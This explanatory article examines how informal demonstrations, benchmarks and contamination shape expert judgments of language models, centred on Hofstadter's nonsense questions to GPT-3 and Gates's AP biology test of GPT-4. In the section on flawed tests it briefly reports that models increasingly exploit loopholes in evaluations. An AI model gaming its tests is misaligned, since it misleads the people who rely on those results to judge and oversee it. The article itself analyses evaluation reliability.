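# How experts judge language models from informal demonstrations

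## What an informal demonstration is and how much it can show

An informal demonstration of a language model is a trial in which one person or a small group chooses a few questions and judges the answers, without a fixed protocol. Experts often form their first view of a new model this way, by typing in problems from their own field or watching the model's makers question it, sometimes months before the public can use it. Between 2022 and 2026, some scientists, mathematicians and technology executives recorded what they thought of the answers in such trials. How much these trials can show depends partly on how a model produces an answer and partly on where the questions came from.

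### Language models and why their answers vary

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a *prompt* (the text a person gives it to answer) and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers train the model to do this rather than writing the rules by hand, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Finally, they build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system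 that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Someone who tries out ChatGPT is therefore testing the whole system, and a right answer may come partly from a web search.

Many recent models are *reasoning models*, which developers have trained to write out long working before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended this line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans. Someone who tried the riddle on only one of these models would have formed quite a different idea of what language models can do, depending on which one they tried.

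A single model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token comes up about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the program should always pick the likeliest token, which should remove the randomness.

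In practice, a model's output can still vary at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and further splits followed. The texts differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on its load. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. When the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were the same.

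Most of these differences are harmless, but some are not. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. It also notes that a provider may release a new version under an old model name without announcing it. So a tester who asks a question once has seen only one sample from a distribution of possible answers, and a colleague who repeats the question a month later may be sampling from a different distribution.

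### Benchmarks, access and flawed tests

The usual formal alternative is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, given to many models in the same way. Benchmarks vary a lot in size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions one with 500 programming tasks, one with around 300 research-level mathematics problems and one with only 15 competition problems. Benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. One made up of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

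A benchmark score lets people compare models and can be checked by others, but it may be a poor guide to how useful a model is. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap": results from pre-release tests often seem to overstate practical value because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. In an informal demonstration, testers can take questions from their own work and follow up on strange answers. But another tester would have asked something else, and there is no agreed rule for what counts as a good reply, so the results are harder to compare or check.

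Several of the best-known demonstrations relied on *pre-release access*, which is permission to use a model before the public can, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders cannot repeat such a trial at the time, and the tester may have to wait before describing it.

*Elicitation* is the choice of prompt, tools and number of attempts, and it affects how much of its ability a model shows. A clumsy prompt can produce a bad result, and a good result may be the only one of ten attempts that the audience saw. Benchmark protocols are supposed to specify these choices, but in an informal demonstration the tester often makes them on the spot and may not record them.

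A *test flaw* is any feature of a test that lets a model answer well without the ability the test was meant to show. Experts most readily suspect *contamination*, where the questions or answers were in the model's training data. In a *leak*, the answer reached the model another way, such as through the prompt or a document it could search. A *fresh test*, which is a new test of the same kind written after the training data was collected, deals with contamination but not with a hint in the wording of the question. Scoring can also be flawed. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

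Lastly, models make *uneven errors*, also called jaggedness. They fail tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that models reach gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Examinations for people work because human abilities are correlated. A student who can do the hard problems can nearly always do the easy ones, so the examiner need not ask them all. People who assume that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a model, which is called *human projection*, apply the same shortcut to models, where it may not work.

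### What people do when they try out a model

The practice is known in slang as "vibe-testing". One study of it, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media. The group was far from typical of the public: 47% described themselves as experts in AI or machine learning, nearly all the rest had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and another 14% were not sure whether they had.

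The most common methods were trying tasks from one's own work (73%) and comparing the outputs of different models (65%). Only 39% said they typically reran a prompt to see whether the answer held up, so most did not routinely check for the random variation described above. About half improvised their prompts each time, and 10% had a consistent set. About 18% had what the survey called a "golden prompt", a test they always use to judge a new model quickly.

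Among those who answered the question, 86% had at some point found a model significantly better or worse than its reported scores suggested. This only requires having met one such model, which a heavy user of many models could hardly avoid. When asked how closely their impressions matched published results in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, half of them chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 1. They most often said that benchmarks failed to capture how well a model fit their own way of working (61%) and its style or tone (41%), although they put correctness first by a wide margin when judging answers themselves.

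Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public reports in which people compared models, made up of 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. They chose reports that were concrete and varied, so the collection doesn't show how common any habit is. They used it to list the ways such tests differ. Seven concern the input, such as how much the prompt leaves unsaid, and eleven concern the judging, such as how tiring the answer is to read. Based on these differences, they define vibe-testing as testing in which the tester adapts both the question and the standard of judgment.

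They then checked whether adapting both makes a difference. They took 100 short problems from each of two programming benchmarks, invented four users ranging from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and had language models rewrite the problems as each user might have put them. Other language models compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer worked, it won; otherwise the models judged on style and fit. One comparison was between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and the smaller, weaker GPT-OSS-20B. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the beginner's comparisons with the original wording and 77% with the personalised wording. Its share rose from 1% to 55% for the intermediate learner and fell from 91% to 58% for the advanced developer. Rewording the problems neutrally hardly changed the results.

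GPT-5.1 tended to give terse solutions, while the smaller model tended to write like a tutor, which suits a beginner. When the prompt asked for an explanation, GPT-5.1 gave one. The original prompt therefore seems to have mostly measured the models' default styles, and a tester who saw only those answers could have mistaken a difference in style for a difference in ability.

The size of these shifts is less certain. Two of the three judges were also the models being compared. Six graduate students checked a sample, and pairs of them agreed 94% of the time on the original prompts but only 40% of the time on the personalised ones, which is no better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the validation inconclusive. The experiment also covers only short coding tasks. It gives decent evidence that how a question is framed can change which model looks better, but much weaker evidence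 of how often this would happen for real people.

### What a few right answers support

Suppose it is clear which answers are correct, and the only question is how often a model gets them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues for treating the questions in a test as a sample and reporting the resulting uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to a handful of questions that an expert types in.

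Let θ be the model's true success rate over some large pool of tasks. If someone draws n tasks at random from that pool, the chance that the model gets all of them right is θ^n. This chance is exactly 5% when θ is 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call the one-sided 95% lower bound. With any lower success rate, a perfect run would happen less than one time in twenty. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the corresponding upper bound on the rate of side effects for small medical trials in which no patient suffers one, and they warn against concluding from a few such patients that a treatment is harmless.

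When there is one mistake, the formula gains a term to account for every question the mistake could have been on. Bill Gates saw GPT-4 get 59 out of 60 questions right on a biology exam. For that score, solving θ^60 + 60·θ^59·(1 − θ) = 0.05 gives a θ of about 0.92.

| Right answers | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
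| 59 of 60 | 92% |
| 60 of 60 | 95% |

A model that fails nineteen times in twenty can still get one answer right, and a model that gets a quarter of such questions wrong can still get ten right in a row. Failures are no more informative. After one wrong answer the true success rate could be as high as 95%, and after two it could be as high as 78%.

These are exact bounds of the type Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, and current software for scoring models, such as the Python library *evalci* (2026), still offers the method. (Such programs often report a two-sided interval, which for 59 out of 60 starts a little lower, at 91%.) The more familiar error bars, which use a normal approximation, are unreliable here. Bowyer and colleagues show that they have zero width when a model gets every question right, even if there were only three questions. In their simulations, even with 100 questions,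 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious and prefer one that starts from a prior belief. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand, the 5% point after n right answers is 0.05^(1/(n+1)). After one right answer, that gives 22%, compared with 5% from the exact method. After ten, it gives 76%, close to the figure in the table. So with only one or two questions, the estimate depends heavily on the prior belief.

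All of this assumes that the questions are a random sample of the tasks one cares about, each drawn independently. Informal demonstrations almost never meet that assumption. Sixty questions from a biology exam may come close to a random sample of biology exam questions, but they are not a sample of biologists' daily work, so the 92% does not apply to that work. Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several reading questions about one passage, where a model will tend to get them all right if the passage is easy for it. A mathematician may learn little more from ten questions about one theorem than from two.

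Hand-picking does more damage, because it can push the result in either direction by an unknown amount. A sceptic looks for questions that the model fails, and a company preparing a show looks for questions that it handles well. If a model succeeds half the time on every question, and a presenter runs each prompt five times beforehand and shows the best result, the audience will see a success on 97% of the questions. It will see ten successes out of ten about 73% of the time, and anyone who then applies the table will conclude that the success rate is at least 74%, when it is 50%. Viewers can't correct for this unless the presenter discloses the discarded attempts.

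Hand-picked questions are better suited to showing whether a model can do a certain thing at all. One success may be enough for this, and it does not matter much that the tester chose the question, as long as luck is an unlikely explanation. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options. Nobody arrives at a correct two-page proof by guessing, but the proof, or something close to it, may already have been in the training data or the prompt.

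## Douglas Hofstadter's nonsense questions to GPT-3

Even if one success can show that a model is able to do something, one failure doesn't show that it isn't, since the failure may be due to how the tester asked. An early public dispute about this began in June 2022, when The Economist published an essay by Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds arise from mindless parts. He and a colleague, David Bender, had been inventing absurd questions for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

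### The questions and what Hofstadter concluded

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious*, Hofstadter reports nine of the questions. When the two men asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked for the date of the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt, it gave October 2016. It also answered that a violin will break into four parts if a jelly bean lands on it. It did not object to any of the nine questions.

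Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. The argument is that a good answer to an ordinary question is weak evidence of understanding, because GPT-3 may be drawing on text that already answers it. But nobody has written about dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, and a system that had concepts of salt and galaxies would notice that the question makes no sense. GPT-3 answered that the galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts. Hofstadter concluded that there were no concepts behind its fluent prose, and that people who came away impressed had fed it "slow pitches" instead of "curveballs".

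This design guards quite well against contamination, but one of the nine questions was less absurd than it looked. In a reply that month, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, the LessWrong user rictic pointed out that a Sudanese refugee had very nearly walked across the Channel through the tunnel in 2015.

The essay was mainly about consciousness, which Hofstadter thought was at least decades away in machines. He allowed that networks that could also see and act might one day recognise absurd questions, and warned readers that his forecasting record was not impressive.

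### A more favourable view from a different set of questions

On 9 June 2022 The Economist published *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI team at Google. Agüera y Arcas (2022) describes a conversation with LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google had not released. The conversation was about three children in a playground. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion while glancing at Ramesh, Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested that Lucy might feel slighted, or think Mateo was a bully. Agüera y Arcas then asked why, if Ramesh had tried to play with Lucy earlier, he might be pleased now. LaMDA answered that Lucy was learning that Mateo might not always be a good playmate.

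Agüera y Arcas took this as evidence that LaMDA could model people who are modelling other people, because it had described what Ramesh felt about what Lucy had learned about Mateo. After such exchanges, Agüera y Arcas "felt the ground shift" and increasingly sensed that he was talking to something intelligent. But the second question gave LaMDA a large hint by mentioning Ramesh's earlier wish to play with Lucy. LaMDA's answer fits the story but doesn't mention jealousy, so a reader who sees jealousy in it is supplying part of that interpretation.

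Neither Hofstadter's questions nor Agüera y Arcas's could easily have led to the other man's conclusion. Agüera y Arcas's questions to LaMDA about the playground all had sensible answers, so LaMDA could not fail in the way GPT-3 did. Hofstadter's published questions barely tested GPT-3's knowledge of people. Hofstadter granted that GPT-3 often did splendidly on easy questions, and Agüera y Arcas admitted that language models made "absurd blunders", but neither printed examples of these. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) describes a private email debate in which Hofstadter and three other sceptics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the writer Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

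The two models also differed in that Google had trained LaMDA further on conversation. Agüera y Arcas described this training in an essay for the journal Daedalus earlier that year. Raters gave an answer credit for being both sensible and specific. When the question was "What is your favorite island in the world?", they marked down "I don't know" because it was sensible but not specific. This training discouraged LaMDA from admitting ignorance, so it might well have supplied a date for the bridge's journey too.

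Agüera y Arcas's favourable view had limits. That same month a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Artificial sentience* (2022), Agüera y Arcas was one of two Google managers who had looked into the claim and dismissed it. His Daedalus essay defended a different thesis, that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". On this view, if a model passes every test of understanding that anyone can devise, there is no further question of whether it understands. But failures also count, so someone who holds this view needs to explain why GPT-3 failed Hofstadter's test.

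### How the prompt affected the answers

The most common explanation, poor elicitation, was already two years old. In 2020 Kevin Lacker, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, had asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has (it answered one) and how to sporgle a morgle ("by using a sporgle"). When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

Lacker described the set-up carefully. GPT-3 had no special training in answering questions. It continued text, so Lacker first gave it a prompt suggested by OpenAI, which contained five questions with correct answers on matters such as life expectancy and past presidents. After this prompt, the most likely text to follow a sixth question is another short, confident answer, and an objection that the question is meaningless would break the pattern. GPT-3 had been trained to predict text, whether or not the text was true, and an invented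 answer was often a better prediction than an objection.

A commenter on rictic's post noted that when a tester asks several questions in one session, each invented answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes further inventions more likely. Hofstadter does not say in his essay what prompt came before the questions, or whether they all belonged to one session.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker that the text before the conversation was what mattered. Cammarata added to that text a description of a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense. Arram Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, using a longer prompt and a temperature of zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only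 one about how to calculate the volume of a square, a mistake people make too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it wrongly rejected were unanswerable, such as what Sabeti had in his pocket.

After Hofstadter's essay, other people also tested GPT-3 with nonsense questions. Rictic used Cammarata's "yo be real" wording and flipped a coin before each question to choose between a real one and a nonsense one. In a single attempt with the default settings, Rictic reported, GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) asked GPT-3 two of Hofstadter's questions under two different prompts. When the prompt only described a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 gave a Channel record and a date for the bridge. It replied "Nonsense" to both questions when he added a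 line saying that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense.

Sejnowski proposed that a language model mirrors its interviewer, giving clever answers to a clever one and silly answers to a silly one. This would explain why Hofstadter and Agüera y Arcas saw such different things. He suggested testing the idea by having people rate the intelligence of interviewers and models separately, then checking whether the two sets of ratings correlate. Three interviews, with different models and on different subjects, are far too few to settle the question.

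These repeat trials partly support Hofstadter. GPT-3 gave him a Channel record of 18 hours and 33 minutes, gave Sejnowski 10 hours and 33 minutes, and gave one of rictic's readers 14 hours and 45 minutes. A model that had learned a record, even a false one, would probably have been more consistent. GPT-3 was making the answers up, as Hofstadter thought, but the trials cast doubt on the further claim that it could not have done otherwise.

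The writer Gwern Branwen, who had spent weeks experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, turned this into the general rule that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. Gwern asks whether any prompt works, because the failure of one prompt may be the tester's fault. He compares this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner. The child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly do well by accident, so a low score may be very weak evidence of low ability.

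Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or sourcing, such as "I think it's" or "Wikipedia says it's", to prompts for factual questions, and found that accuracy varied by more than 80%.

Taken strictly, however, Gwern's rule would make it impossible to find out that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. It seems more reasonable to treat one failure as weak evidence that becomes fairly strong if the model also fails with many other sensible prompts, written by people who wanted it to succeed. The rule should also count a success as evidence of ability only if the prompt doesn't do the hard part for the model, as Hofstadter's defenders thought the "yo be real" prompt did.

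### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Hofstadter observed GPT-3's performance and inferred that it had no competence. The "yo be real" trials suggest that it had at least some ability to tell sense from nonsense, which the usual question-and-answer format did not bring out.

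One commenter on rictic's post argued that announcing that some questions will be nonsense makes the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader assumes that a question makes sense unless there is strong evidence otherwise. A student who understands the subject has that evidence and will spot a trick question in an exam, while one who doesn't will try to answer it.

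The commenter's rough guesses show how large the difference might be. If GPT-3 starts by giving a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense and must reach 80% before rejecting it, the odds have to go from 1:9,999 to 4:1, so the evidence in the question must favour nonsense by a factor of about 40,000. If the announcement raises the starting chance to 1 in 3, the odds only have to go from 1:2 to 4:1, a factor of 8. Crude clues could supply that, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in one sentence. Other readers replied that GPT-3 was only continuing a text in which questions get answers, not judging whether the questions made sense. If so, we can infer little about what evidence it had from its failure to object.

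If GPT-3 was relying on crude clues, it should also reject questions that are meaningful but odd. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) tested this ten days after Agüera y Arcas's essay appeared. His prompt told GPT-3 to answer the question, admit to not knowing, or reply "yo be real" to pure nonsense. GPT-3 rejected the question of whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, although the question is meaningful and the answer is certainly yes. Asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, it answered that it did not know. It correctly rejected a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. From a very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

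Sabeti had found the same weakness. In the early version of the prompt, both questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed that. But one of the two nonsense questions asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Even in Sejnowski's more impressive transcript, GPT-3 mistakenly labelled "How tall is an ant?" as nonsense on the grounds that ants vary in size, and Sejnowski counted this among the reasoned replies.

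Settings also affected these results. One of rictic's readers wrote a list of obscure but meaningful questions, and GPT-3 handled many of them badly. Another reader then had GPT-3 generate 20 answers to each question and keep the one it rated most probable. For most of the doubtful questions, it then answered that there was no record or no agreed answer, but it now dismissed a simple question about whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

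So GPT-3 was probably able to recognize some absurd questions but easy to mislead, which is more than Hofstadter allowed and less than rictic claimed. Even if this ability had been perfect, Hofstadter would still have had a point, because a system that has to be told to watch for nonsense lacks something that people have. People who ask a question with a false premise usually don't know it is false, so they can't put a warning in the prompt and have to depend on what the model does without one.

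OpenAI's later models handled such questions better. When ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, a commenter on rictic's post reported that it handled all of the questions correctly without any special instructions. By then, OpenAI had trained its models on human feedback about their answers. If this extra training was enough to change the behaviour, that suggests much of the competence was already there, although ChatGPT also ran on a newer model. New questions would have been a better test, since Hofstadter's had been public for nearly six months.

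### How Hofstadter's view changed

Hofstadter's views had changed by the time of a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023. According to the transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he now felt that with systems like GPT-4 there was "something more there" that merited the word "I". He thought they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that they might overtake people very soon, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty. He found this terrifying, thought about it every day and described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He expanded on these views to the newspaper columnist David Brooks.

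What had prompted this? Some mathematicians changed their minds after putting problems to one model after another, but Hofstadter did not mention any new trial of his own, or the criticism of the old one. Hofstadter pointed instead to a long series of achievements, from chess and Go to translation, answering hard questions and writing poetry, which had been arriving faster and faster. There was also a theoretical surprise. As Aaronson recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the thesis that intelligence depends on self-reference and "strange loops". Yet in a language model, signals pass through the network in one direction only. Hofstadter said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. (Other readers of the transcript objected that there is a loop of a kind, since the model reads each token it has written before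 it picks the next.)

The change was less sudden than it looked, because Hofstadter had already feared for years that machines would surpass people when he called GPT-3 hollow in 2022. A commenter on the same transcript quotes a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, which describes a meeting at Google in May 2014. At the meeting, which Agüera y Arcas organised, Hofstadter told about 20 engineers that he was terrified by AI. He also admitted that he had been "dead wrong" to predict in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess.

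In a July 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Mill (2023) quotes in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, Hofstadter called language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reprints a later letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter wrote that such chatbot passages sounded empty, and blamed the reader's belief on the Eliza effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's output, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

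In May 2026 Hofstadter returned to homemade test questions in a paper for a Royal Society journal, *Is there an "I" in AI?*, which Norton quotes at length in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. One model, asked how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, gave a sensible plan, and Hofstadter was stunned by how well its words matched the real world. The model then added that the sharp tip of the upright nail would stop the nail from rolling off, which makes no sense. In a trial by Mitchell, another model proposed balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow.

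Hofstadter wrote that such blunders revived "great doubt" about whether language models have concepts at all, and that this doubt was "a huge relief". In the same paper he granted that their words already have meaning to a limited degree, and that much of the time they do something like passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human one). He suspected that a machine with a real "I" might exist by 2033. In 2022 he had denied that GPT-3 had any concepts because of a handful of absurd answers, but four years later similar mistakes only made him doubt that language models have them, and he openly wanted that doubt to be justified.

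## Bill Gates's biology exam

In June 2022, the month Hofstadter's essay appeared, Bill Gates was also unimpressed by a language model. Gates co-founded Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, and he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. He told the model's developers which result would change his mind, which most people who find a model unconvincing don't do.

### The challenge and the demonstration

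Gates chose the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam as his test. American high-school students take it for college credit, and the top grade is 5. In an August 2023 episode of the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, he recalls calling the model "kind of an idiot savant" and telling OpenAI that he would ignore it until it could get a 5. He thought this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria.

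Gates explains why he chose the exam in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*. The exam tests critical thinking about biology as well as recall of facts, and he wanted a model that could answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He had raised the idea years earlier while answering questions on Reddit, saying that computers could not yet represent knowledge and so could not read a textbook and pass a test.

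OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, got back in touch with Gates in late August, and in early September about thirty people gathered at his house. According to a press account excerpted by the library-research site Digital Scholarship, Brockman gave GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, 60 multiple-choice questions, and Chelsea Voss, who worked on evaluations at OpenAI, marked the answers. The model got 59 right. It also answered six open questions, and an outside expert scored the test a 5.

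The group then asked a question that was not on the exam, "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought the answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He later called the evening's demonstration the most stunning of his life, on a par with first seeing a graphical user interface in 1980, which set Microsoft's agenda for the next fifteen years.

Sources disagree about the date of the test. Gates says September in both the essay and the podcast, while Business Insider's *'The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life'* (2023) says August 2022. That article reports on the podcast, so it may give the date of OpenAI's offer instead. It puts the test five months after the challenge, but Gates's dates put it about three months after.

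### What naming the test in advance does

People who doubted that a machine could pass a test can decide afterwards that the test was too easy. Gates had made this harder for himself by saying beforehand that a pass would be a true breakthrough. He had also chosen the subject himself, so OpenAI could not pick one that suited its model. He had guessed how long a pass would take, so we can see how far off he was.

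This commitment was looser than it sounds, because Gates made it in private and the public accounts all come from after the result. In the press account, he asked for a task that required critical thinking and mentioned the biology exam as one example. Gates is not the only source for the story, however. Sal Khan, who runs the online teaching charity Khan Academy and was the guest on the podcast, says OpenAI told him about the challenge.

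Naming a test in advance also does not show that it is a good test. Hofstadter's prediction about chess failed because the game turned out not to require general intelligence. Someone who watched GPT-4 get a 5 on the biology exam could likewise conclude, perhaps correctly, that the exam requires less critical thinking than Gates supposed.

### How OpenAI could prepare

The more practical drawback is that the developer learns what to prepare for. Khan recalls OpenAI getting in touch because it wanted its next model to be really good at AP Biology. OpenAI asked whether it could use Khan Academy's large library of AP Biology questions to "either evaluate or train". Using them only for evaluation would have been harmless, but training on them would have prepared the model specifically for this exam, which is close to what Gates had tried to rule out. Khan does not say on the podcast how OpenAI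 used them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with the ability Gates had in mind would get a 5 on the exam 90% of the time, and a model without it 5% of the time. A 5 would then multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 18. But if practice on similar questions let a model without the ability get a 5 half the time, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.8. Gates's surprise was reasonable if the first numbers are closer to the truth. That depends on how OpenAI prepared, which the guests had little means of checking.

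Khan's account also makes OpenAI's speed less remarkable. When OpenAI first approached him, it said it was a couple of weeks away from the first training of its new model. OpenAI came back to Gates with a new model, which it must have been planning for some time, and probably did not spend the summer teaching biology to the one he had dismissed. Gates's forecast was badly wrong, but this may mostly show that he didn't know how close the next model was.

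Khan had his own demonstration before the public release. OpenAI showed him one multiple-choice biology question, and both he and the model chose C. One right answer is very weak evidence, but Khan then asked the model to explain why C was right and the other options were wrong, and to write ten more questions like it. The model did this well. A model that had only memorised an answer key could not have done this, although one that had read many study guides might. That weekend OpenAI gave Khan access. He was so absorbed that he couldn't sleep, but he also began to find invented facts and mathematical errors.

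### The exam results OpenAI published

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a table of its results on exams written for people. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) again gives it a 5 in AP Biology, with 58 of 60 multiple-choice answers right and 85% of the marks on six open questions. This fits what Gates saw, as the difference of one answer is negligible. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got a 4, only one grade below the result that Gates had thought was years away.

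The table also shows how much the result depended on Gates's choice of subject. GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on both AP English Language and AP English Literature, which also require critical thinking, arguably more than biology does. If Gates had chosen AP English Literature, OpenAI would have had no success to show him that September, and he might have continued to think of the model as an idiot savant.

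Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on responsible uses of AI, who took the low marks to show that the model was "incapable of abstract creativity". This seems at least as hasty as anything Gates concluded. The English exams ask for timed essays of particular kinds, and a poor essay may come from poor elicitation. The model's answer to the question about the sick child, which was also a writing task, impressed a room full of people.

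Achiam and colleagues checked all these exams for contamination. They removed the spaces and symbols from each question and picked three random 50-character stretches. If any of the three appeared in the pre-training data, they counted the question as contaminated. They then scored the model again without the contaminated questions. They found overlap for about 1% of the biology exam, but for 79% of one English exam and 92% of the other.

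The overlap percentages are a poor guide to how much help the model got, and it did worst where the overlap was greatest. The check covered the text of the question, including any passage printed with it, but not the answer. English exams reprint long extracts from published books, which are likely to be in the training data anyway. Training on an extract does not supply the model with an essay about it.

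The check could also miss a lot. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it superficial and sloppy because it would not catch a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. It could miss genetics problems, for example, which teachers often reuse with new plants and ratios. The check also covered only pre-training, so it would have missed any practice questions that OpenAI used later.

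Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that GPT-4 memorised answers comes from programming contests. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from 2021, the year GPT-4's training data ended. It regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. OpenAI's published contest score was low but sound, because OpenAI had used recent problems. For most other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no clean way to separate old questions from new ones.

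OpenAI took the open biology questions from the 2022 exam, which students sat several months after most of GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to have seen them. It still got 85%. The published grade therefore probably did not come from memorised answers alone, although memorisation may have raised the multiple-choice score. Gates does not say which year's questions his guests saw.

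### What a top grade means for a model

Even if GPT-4 had never seen the questions, its 5 may not mean what a student's 5 means. The exam is designed to rank students, and colleges give credit for a 5 because students who get one tend to cope with harder biology later. Nobody had established that language models with a 5 do too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model has read so many similar questions that it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a student needs. They also argue that any two exam questions in a field are more like each other than like the work professionals do.

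This is a strong objection to using the grade to forecast how useful GPT-4 would be to a biologist. It is a weaker objection to using the exam as Gates first intended, to learn whether a model could answer unfamiliar questions that require some thought. The six written answers are better evidence of that than the 59 correct multiple-choice answers. Those 59 support a success rate of at least about 92% on similar questions, but a model can choose the right option for a bad reason, and an examiner can see the reasoning in a written answer.

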